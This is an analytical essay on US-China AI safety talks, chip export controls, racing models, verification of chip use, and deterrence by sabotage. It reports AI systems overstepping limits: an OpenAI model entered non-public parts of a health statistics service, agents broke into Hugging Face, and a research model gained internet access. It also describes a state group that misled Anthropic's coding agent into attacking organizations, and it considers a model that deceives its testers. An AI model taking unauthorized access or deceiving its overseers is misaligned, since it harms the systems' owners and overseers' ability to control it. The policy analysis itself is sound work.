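Public documents do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents require a warning, or how the other side should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's health ministry, OpenAI would probably have learned of the break-in before any American official did, and Washington could have warned Beijing only if the company had told US officials quickly. Those officials would then have had to decide whether an intrusion with no known harm was serious enough to report.

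If Chinese investigators had already traced the intrusion to the United States, a late call could sound like an excuse. Even a prompt call would not prove that the break-in was an accident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

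The threshold for reporting incidents has to be low enough for warnings to arrive in time to help, which they usually wouldn't if the governments reported only disasters. But if it is too low, the channel's staff might stop treating messages as urgent. For example, if each country's AI companies had 500 minor incidents a year and reported them all, the channel would carry nearly three messages a day.

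The two countries' armed forces have worked out procedures of this kind for ships and aircraft. They signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, meet twice a year, and review how well both sides follow a code for unplanned encounters at sea. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that officers held one of these meetings in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a similar habit of talking about AI before a crisis begins.

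### Scientists' own channels

Scientists have held their own talks since October 2023, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety first brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers. BIS first tightened its chip controls that month. The participants do not negotiate for their governments, but they publish joint statements. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, they recommended research on ways to verify claims about AI systems.

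China also took part in the interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024, a review led by Britain. Thirty countries contributed, including the United States. Rivals can easily cooperate on such a review because it mostly summarizes published research, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments might try to influence its conclusions to suit their interests.

In February 2025 China introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, rather than a single government laboratory. Foreign scientists therefore have several possible partners, but it may be unclear which of them speaks for the government, and an American university would have to check each member against the export and funding blacklists.

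### Zhipu

In May 2024, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish plans for identifying and managing severe risks, and to define in them when a model would be too dangerous to release. In January 2025, BIS restricted exports to Zhipu by adding it to the Entity List, accusing it of using AI research to advance China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

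A company can take steps to keep its models from helping terrorists while working for its country's armed forces, as several American developers do, so the accusation does not contradict Zhipu's safety promises. But the listing makes it harder for Americans to help Zhipu keep them.

Suppose an American laboratory has written private tests of hacking ability and wants to try them on a Zhipu model before release. Sending the test software to Beijing would probably require a license, because the software is unpublished and Zhipu is on the Entity List. Zhipu could send its model to the United States instead, but the laboratory might still need a license to send back detailed, unpublished findings. The laboratory would avoid both problems by waiting until Zhipu publishes the weights, as CAISI, the US government's testing office, did with GLM-5.2. But by then anyone could have a copy, and it would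 be too late for Zhipu to fix a dangerous flaw before release.

### How much safety research China does

Chinese scientists have been the most common foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, ahead of British ones, according to data that Bucknall and colleagues present. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues left out incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so the figures end almost exactly when the chip controls began and cannot show whether the controls reduced this cooperation.

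These figures also do not cover work that Chinese scientists do without Americans. Company reports provide little information about it either, because Chinese developers publish few safety results for their models. Several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments issued by a think tank under China's industry ministry, but the signatures do not show how much research the companies do or which dangers they study.

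Nobody appears to have measured how much computing power Chinese safety researchers have. Market prices suggest that the best Chinese models are expensive to study in China. The two H200 servers needed just to load Kimi K3 would cost more than 12 million yuan (about $1.8 million) at October 2026 prices in mainland China. A university could study a smaller model for much less, but it might miss behavior that appears only in the largest systems. It could also rent servers or use Huawei chips, though it might have to spend time adapting its tools to those chips.

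Access to American models depends more on company policy than on export law. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a researcher in Beijing has no ordinary way to test their models' safeguards. In June 2026, the US government briefly required a license for foreigners to access Anthropic's two most advanced models. Chinese researchers can still download American open-weight models and publish what they find.

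### What rivals can safely share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accidental explosion.

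AI safety research is sometimes hard to separate from the technology it is meant to control. Developers train models on people's judgments of the models' answers partly to make the models safer, but the same training makes them more useful. An American laboratory that shared a better version of this method could help a Chinese competitor build a better product. Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask whether a joint project would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do damage. They apply these questions to four kinds of work.

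| Kind of work | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data center's equipment and weak points, or a partner hides a flaw in the method |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government shapes the standard to favor its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or software for safety experiments | A partner uses them to build more capable or harmful models |
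| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon | The tests reveal sensitive knowledge about weapons |

The paper describes verification and protocols as the easier places to start. Verification confirms a claim that one side has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about how to build a model. Suppose a company says a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors know it ran on 10,000 H100s for 50 days, they can calculate, without seeing the model or its training data, that the chips could have performed at most about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, even on 8-bit numbers.

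It is harder to confirm that the company did not use other chips elsewhere. Export controls complicate this. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and their buyers have good reason not to declare them, because that could expose their suppliers. The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to use Huawei's processors, so a checking method built into Nvidia's chips would miss part of China's computing power. Some proposed methods would work with any kind of chip, but they are at an early stage.

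*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verification makes agreements possible even between countries that distrust each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could also help someone cheat. A partner might also build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people who find flaws, though publishing the methods would show potential cheats what they had to defeat.

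Protocols could be useful immediately, because the September agreement lacks a common definition of an incident and a list of the information each side should share. Officials could write both without exchanging model code. The two countries could also agree on how to test AI models for biological-weapons risks and report the results without showing each other the test questions.

The four-part comparison rests on the authors' judgment, not on measurements of past projects, and it does not compare the benefits. Some of the authors have a professional interest in cooperation because they work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But their ranking is plausible and broadly matches American export law, which restricts advanced chips but not published research or general standards. Funding rules do not make the same distinction. Under the National Science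 Foundation's planned ban, a grant could not pay for work with a blacklisted Chinese university even if the project aimed to prevent AI accidents.

### Do the controls hurt the talks or help them?

Critics say the export controls destroy the trust that safety talks need, while supporters say Beijing negotiates because it wants them lifted. The order of events partly supports both views.

| Date | Export controls | Talks |
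|---|---|---|
| August–October 2022 | The United States introduces chip controls (October) | China suspends military maritime talks over Taiwan (August) |
| October–November 2023 | BIS tightens the chip controls (October) | Biden and Xi discuss AI (November) |
| April–May 2024 | No major change | Maritime talks resume, and officials discuss AI in Geneva |
| November 2024–January 2025 | BIS restricts memory and more chipmaking tools (December), then lists Zhipu (January) | Biden and Xi reach an understanding on nuclear weapons (November) |
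| September–November 2025 | BIS extends its blacklist to subsidiaries, then suspends the extension | The two countries reach a trade truce |
| May–September 2026 | No major change | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 16–19, 2026 | BIS restricts rented chips | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

Tighter controls have not always ended safety talks. Biden and Xi discussed AI a month after the second round of chip rules, and AI remained a subject at the Shenzhen summit. The long gap in talks after January 2025 fits the critics' claim better, but Trump took office that month and soon began a trade war with China, so the controls may not have caused the gap. The maritime talks broke down over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, two months before the first chip controls, and resumed while those controls were in force.

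Holding a summit is weak evidence of cooperation. Xi was hosting a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and had strong reasons not to quarrel with his most important guest. If the controls did damage cooperation, Chinese engineers might instead be telling their American counterparts less, which outsiders cannot see. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of safety talks had probably shrunk after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. This suggests unpredictable American policy may do more harm than strict policy.

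Export controls may also push Beijing to negotiate, but that pressure would help AI safety only if Chinese officials believed that cooperating on safety could win them relief. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day". However, Greer's statement that controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks gives Chinese officials little reason to expect relief in return for cooperating on safety. Keeping the subjects separate does help Washington in one way, by giving Beijing less opportunity to demand chips in return for answering an emergency call.

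BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, and China announced sweeping limits on rare-earth exports the next month. Both governments then shelved their measures, in the clearest bargain over export controls. Each side's measure had given the other a reason to make a deal, but the deal covered trade rather than AI safety.

American leverage may also be shrinking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Xi used to raise export controls regularly with Biden. He attributed their absence from the September summit to China's growing confidence in its own chips. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. China still has far less AI computing power than the United States, so the controls still have some effect.

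Talks can also affect export controls. Shortly before Trump's trip to China, reporters asked him about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing. He replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there", and US media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits. His wish for a good summit seems to have delayed some restrictions, though not the rule on rented chips.

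The threat from AI itself may explain the dialogue better than chip policy does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a serious enough threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. Break-ins by OpenAI's rogue agents probably added urgency in September, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May, before the break-ins, to hold talks. Chan suggests in The Straits Times that Trump is also more willing to approve discussions because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, and if the controls have helped to preserve the American lead, they may have encouraged Washington more than Beijing to talk.

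There have been so few talks, amid so many other disputes, that the order of events cannot show whether export controls damage safety cooperation. The MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, may provide a better test. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such limits were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If Congress passes the act and China suspends the AI dialogue while continuing to negotiate over trade, that would be the strongest evidence so far that export controls do damage cooperation on safety.

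## Whether decoupling raises or lowers catastrophic risk

Decoupling could make catastrophic misuse of AI less likely and war more likely. Export controls probably delay some groups that would misuse dangerous models, although many of those groups have other ways to get them. The controls may also lengthen the American lead in AI, but a lead helps people keep control of AI only if American companies use it to slow down, and OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks or less. The danger of war probably rises as China falls further behind. Nobody has measured these effects, so both sides of the debate rely on predictions.

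Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. They list five ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task, could cause one. Someone could misuse it to seize power, AI with the wrong goals could take over, or one country could attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Rapid change could also weaken society until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand control to AI without meaning to. Solving alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers intend, would directly remove only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. A policy that helps with alignment can still make misuse or war more likely.

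### Keeping dangerous models from more people

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. If fewer governments, companies and criminal groups can get those chips, fewer can train a model that helps design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, so catastrophic misuse becomes less likely. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes this case and recommends treating AI chips more like uranium, with strict tracking of where they go and built-in limits on what the most advanced ones can do.

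The weakness of the argument is that people can misuse a model without training it or owning the chips it runs on. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told the American company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then had it attack about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and broke into a small number of the organizations.

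Commey offers a way to calculate how much closing one of several routes to a dangerous AI model would delay a hostile actor. He studied the release of open weights, but the same arithmetic applies to chip controls. Suppose a hostile government could train its own model, steal one or wait for someone to publish one, with constant, independent success rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 per year. The combined rate is 1 per year, so the average wait is 12 months. Completely blocking the first route lowers the rate to 0.7 and raises the average wait to about 17 months. A small terrorist group could never have trained a model anyway, so blocking that route would not delay it.

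Chip controls may hinder such groups more indirectly than directly. If a chip shortage delays the next Chinese open-weight flagship by six months, groups that rely on downloaded models wait six months longer for its abilities, and so do the small companies and volunteers who would use it to find and fix flaws in their software.

Having fewer developers also gives more power to those that remain. Supporters of the controls worry that China would use AGI to entrench totalitarian rule, at home or worldwide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept this fear as reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

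### A lead that could pay for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI were reportedly influential in Washington, argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. For export controls to reduce risk this way, they must lengthen the American lead, the longer lead must let developers stop without losing first place, and developers must actually stop when they find a serious problem.

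For example, a developer that is six months ahead might discover that its newest model deceives its testers. If the repair takes four months, the developer is still two months ahead. With a lead of only one month, it would end up three months behind, so its managers would have a strong reason to release the model unrepaired.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports strict chip controls. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. This is an argument about which states should build AGI first, and it supports the case for caution only if those states would also be more careful.

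Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would be. They note that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would be aligned. They also object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would let the United States get that far without attacking.

The mid-2026 lead of roughly four to eight months could leave enough time for a repair that takes a few months, but it would be far too short if alignment needed years of research.

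### Hostility and cut corners

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect rivalry to make developers less careful. They define a country as racing if its main aim is to reach AGI first, so it avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its competitors. Both sides cut precautions because precautions take time and each fears what the other would do with AGI. If competition doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

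Export controls can slow a competitor without requiring the country that imposes them to hurry. A government could deny China chips and still make its own companies pass strict safety tests. The objection to racing therefore applies to export controls only if they provoke China to race, or if politicians who support them also reject safety rules at home.

There is some evidence that politicians use the rivalry in this way. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the ban as an extreme example of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. But the rivalry is older than the chip controls, and supporters could have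 made the same argument without them.

Abiri argues that this sacrifice achieves very little because AI leads disappear within months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads are that short, they also give the leading country little time for caution. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls are meant to prolong the lead, and the gap has probably grown since mid-2026.

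Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the options in a table of payoffs, which only rank the outcomes in a country's order of preference. Where they think supporters of racing would assign different payoffs, they add those in parentheses.

| A country's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (4) | 1 (2) |

With the supporters' numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. The paper assigns a lower value to racing alone, because it may not bring lasting dominance, and to a two-sided race, because of its dangers. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, since a country that races still does at least as well as one that doesn't, whatever its rival does.

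Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's choice changes what its rival does. If racing makes the rival race and holding back makes it hold back, the real choice is between 1 and 3. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, a situation they consider unrealistic.

### A model of two racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

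A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a distance *d*. The second team has two options:

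- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d* and win, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *d*.

The two options are equally good when *s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = *d*/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its precautions and overtaking. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

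| Invented case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Controls raise only the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Controls also raise enmity a little | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls also raise enmity a lot | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

In this example the controls lengthen the lead by half, so they reduce the danger as long as enmity rises by less than half, from 0.5 to below 0.75. More generally, controls help if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. The derivation uses the second team's enmity, because that team decides whether to cut its precautions. If China is second, Beijing's reaction to the controls matters more than Washington's attitude to China.

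But the leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American company. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1, an American rival 0.9 and a Chinese rival 0.8. Controls that push the Chinese team down to 0.7 still leave the leader 0.1 ahead of the American rival. If the enmity between all the teams is 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.2.

The Chinese team could still matter if American companies minded losing to each other much less. With an enmity of 0.2, the American rival would tolerate a safety level of 0.5 (0.1/0.2). The Chinese team, with an enmity of 0.5, would tolerate only 0.4 (0.2/0.5). The leader would have to satisfy both, so its safety level could be no higher than 0.4. This is an extension of the published model, in which every pair of teams has the same enmity.

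The model also supports the argument for fewer developers. If teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, if everyone knows them, and if enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues left much of what matters in the real dispute out of their model. The teams in it cannot go to war, misuse a working AI, share safety research or sign an agreement. A team's capability never changes, so the leading team cannot stop for three months and then resume. Nobody knows how to measure enmity on the model's scale from 0 to 1, so the formula can show which changes would matter but cannot predict the effect of a particular export rule.

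### What each side knows about the other

Critics of decoupling worry that it hides each country's progress and accidents from the other. A developer that doesn't know its rival is far behind may rush unnecessarily, and one that never hears about another laboratory's accident may repeat it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could enter a crisis each believing it was stronger.

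Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make a race more dangerous. The next table applies their formulas to two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

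Teams are most careful when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because they can't tell whether cutting precautions would win them the race. A team has more reason to cut precautions if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind.

Decoupling can at most move developers from the bottom row of the table to the middle one, because they would still know their own capabilities. This move doesn't change the danger at the highest level of enmity, but raises it from 42% to 56% at the lower level. The model therefore gives some support to the critics' worry about secrecy when relations are only moderately hostile. In other cases, such as when capability matters more and enmity is high, the middle row is safer.

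The model leaves out the stronger reason to want openness, which is that each country can learn from the other's accidents. Published reports still cross the border. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR each published an investigation that anyone in Beijing could read. Chinese companies publish few safety results, so much less information reaches the United States. Chinese spies probably also learn much about American progress, because no major AI company can yet keep out a determined government.

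### Have American companies spent their lead on safety?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some evidence on whether developers will stop when they find a problem. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and reject press reports that the models had "gone rogue".

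On August 18, about a month after the break-in became public, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said frontier training now runs without live internet access.

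The two pauses total about 25 days, or about a fifth of a four-month lead over China and a tenth of an eight-month lead. The first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI also had close American competitors at the time, so it did not need a secure lead to stop for two weeks. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop briefly after a visible failure. A lead over China would matter more for a pause of several months, and no leading American developer is known to have paused for that long.

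OpenAI had earlier promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. This was before DeepSeek's R1 convinced many people that China was catching up, so fear of losing to China is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Other forms of caution do not use up a lead. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations, which reduced the risk of misuse but still let the company develop stronger models at full speed. It withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a government order, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

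### Chips as leverage for an agreement

Export controls could also reduce risk if the United States offered to relax them in return for safety commitments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety rules for frontier training and check that countries enforced them. Only countries that passed could import large numbers of the best chips.

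Belfield's argument is that every country with frontier ambitions needs these chips, that only a few allied countries can make them, and that those countries can therefore demand safety in return. Many steps in the supply chain depend on a single company, while each of the controlled dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A buyer cannot stockpile its way out either, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. He would introduce the agreement in four phases:

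1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a shared registry, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip, and inspectors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build in security features. One would limit how fast chips can exchange data, which makes large clusters less useful, and another would stop a chip that lacks a regularly renewed permit.
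4. Supplier countries refuse chips to any country that does not follow the agency's rules.

The inspections in the second phase could be fairly small. If a country had secretly diverted 1% of its chips, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time.

Belfield recognizes that his proposed agreement could encourage smuggling and Chinese chipmaking, look unfair to countries outside the group, and antagonize China. He replies that the existing controls already have these effects and that the agreement would at least offer China a way to get chips again. He wrote this in September 2024, when he thought Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was years if not decades away.

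The main technical difficulty is the time needed to develop monitoring tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records can already be used for monitoring. In a cooperative data center, software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has properly tested it against people trying to hide their training runs.

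Counters inside a chip that record how much computation it does would be more useful for a treaty. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for engineers, but the chip's owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Counting from his April 2026 paper, they would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

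By then China may have its own advanced lithography machines, so the technology for a strong agreement might arrive just as the leverage to obtain one runs out. Ansari thinks inspectors could accept imperfect security, as they do with nuclear material, if tampering left detectable signs. That would help, but inspectors would still need access to Chinese-made chips, which the supplier countries do not control.

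Washington is also not using its chips in the way Belfield proposed. The conditions for selling H200s to China do not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Even if they did, Washington could not win concessions by offering a chip that Beijing declines to import. Blackwell chips would be a better offer. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban their sale, which would tighten the controls but leave the president with less to offer in return for concessions on safety.

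### Taiwan

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. As long as Chinese companies can buy them, Beijing has an extra reason not to start a war that could destroy the factories. If export controls cut off China's access, China would lose less from such a war, while the United States and its allies would still lose their main supply. Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

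This loss of mutual dependence is a drawback of the controls, but it is easy to exaggerate. Chinese companies still buy many chips that the controls do not cover, and a war would harm China much more than losing its chip supply would. American reliance on Taiwanese factories also gives the United States a stronger reason to defend the island, which may deter an attack. No available evidence shows that the controls have changed China's plans for Taiwan.

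### Deterrence by sabotage

A government might also attack a rival's AI projects directly. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will not let each other build superintelligence alone. (Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.) They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear balance. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three premises and gives his own probability for each:

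1. China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, substantially slows AI development. The same figures give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That could lead to rebuilding in protected data centers or to a wider war.

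The attacks could range from hacking a training run to cutting a data center's cables, killing researchers or firing missiles. Delaney expects China to start with the milder ones, which would leave time to negotiate.

Export controls probably make the first two premises more likely. China has less reason to attack if it can follow closely behind the United States, if necessary by stealing American models. With too few chips to run and improve a stolen model, it would be less confident in that plan. If controls raised the first premise to 80% and the second to 70%, the chance of an American retreat would rise from 25% to 34%, and the chance of an attack without a retreat from 17% to 22%. Controls meant to secure the American lead could therefore make both a negotiated slowdown and a dangerous confrontation more likely.

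Supporters of deterrence often want strict chip controls too. TIME recommends both, along with stronger American cyberattack capabilities. The two policies partly conflict, because controls that push China further behind also give it more reason to strike early. Delaney notes that someone who wants to keep the threat of sabotage mild might even leave data centers less than perfectly secure, so that rivals could see what was happening inside and would not need missiles to stop it.

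Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but worry about how it could fail. As data centers become harder to hack, deterrence relies more on the threat of military strikes, and a government might bomb a data center because it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence there. Deterrence would also weaken as better algorithms let developers train strong models without huge, visible data centers.

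There are reasons to think China would not attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nuclear powers have avoided direct wars with each other over more obvious threats. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI would struggle to disable a large nuclear arsenal. If he is right, China could fall behind in AI and still deter an invasion. But a government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent may act quickly in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken.

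### The facts in dispute

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could investigate further.

| Disputed fact | Why it matters | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether China is racing to build superintelligence | If it is not, controls could provoke the race that they are supposed to win | Chinese government spending on the largest training runs |
| How long it takes to fix dangerous behavior in AI | A lead of a few months helps only if repairs take a few months | Records of how long developers needed to fix past failures |
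| Whether American companies would stop for months | If they would not, a longer lead buys little safety | A company's decision after a serious failure that it could not fix quickly |
| How large a lead gives a country lasting dominance | The smaller it is, the more China has to fear from falling behind | Tests of how much slightly better AI improves military performance |
| How much controls add to Chinese hostility | Extra hostility can cancel the benefit of a longer lead | Changes in safety cooperation after a new restriction |

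The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were racing, at least in public. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw further signs that no real race had begun, including open-weight releases and researchers who moved freely between countries. Those signs have since weakened. China has proposed requiring licenses to export its largest models, Alibaba has kept Qwen 4 closed, and Washington has restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

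Both sides of the argument depend partly on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a one-generation lead would let a country dominate the others, and suggest that it might need to be many generations ahead. If they are right, a US lead of a few months would give China little to fear and the United States little to gain. Controls would become more dangerous if they turned a short lead into a very long one.

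People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about the policy. Suppose export controls cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 4% but raised the chance of a nuclear war from 1% to 2%. The two risks would still add up to 6%. Someone who thinks a takeover would probably end humanity, but that most people would survive a nuclear war, would favor the controls. Someone who doubts that AI could take over at all would oppose them because they double the risk of nuclear war.
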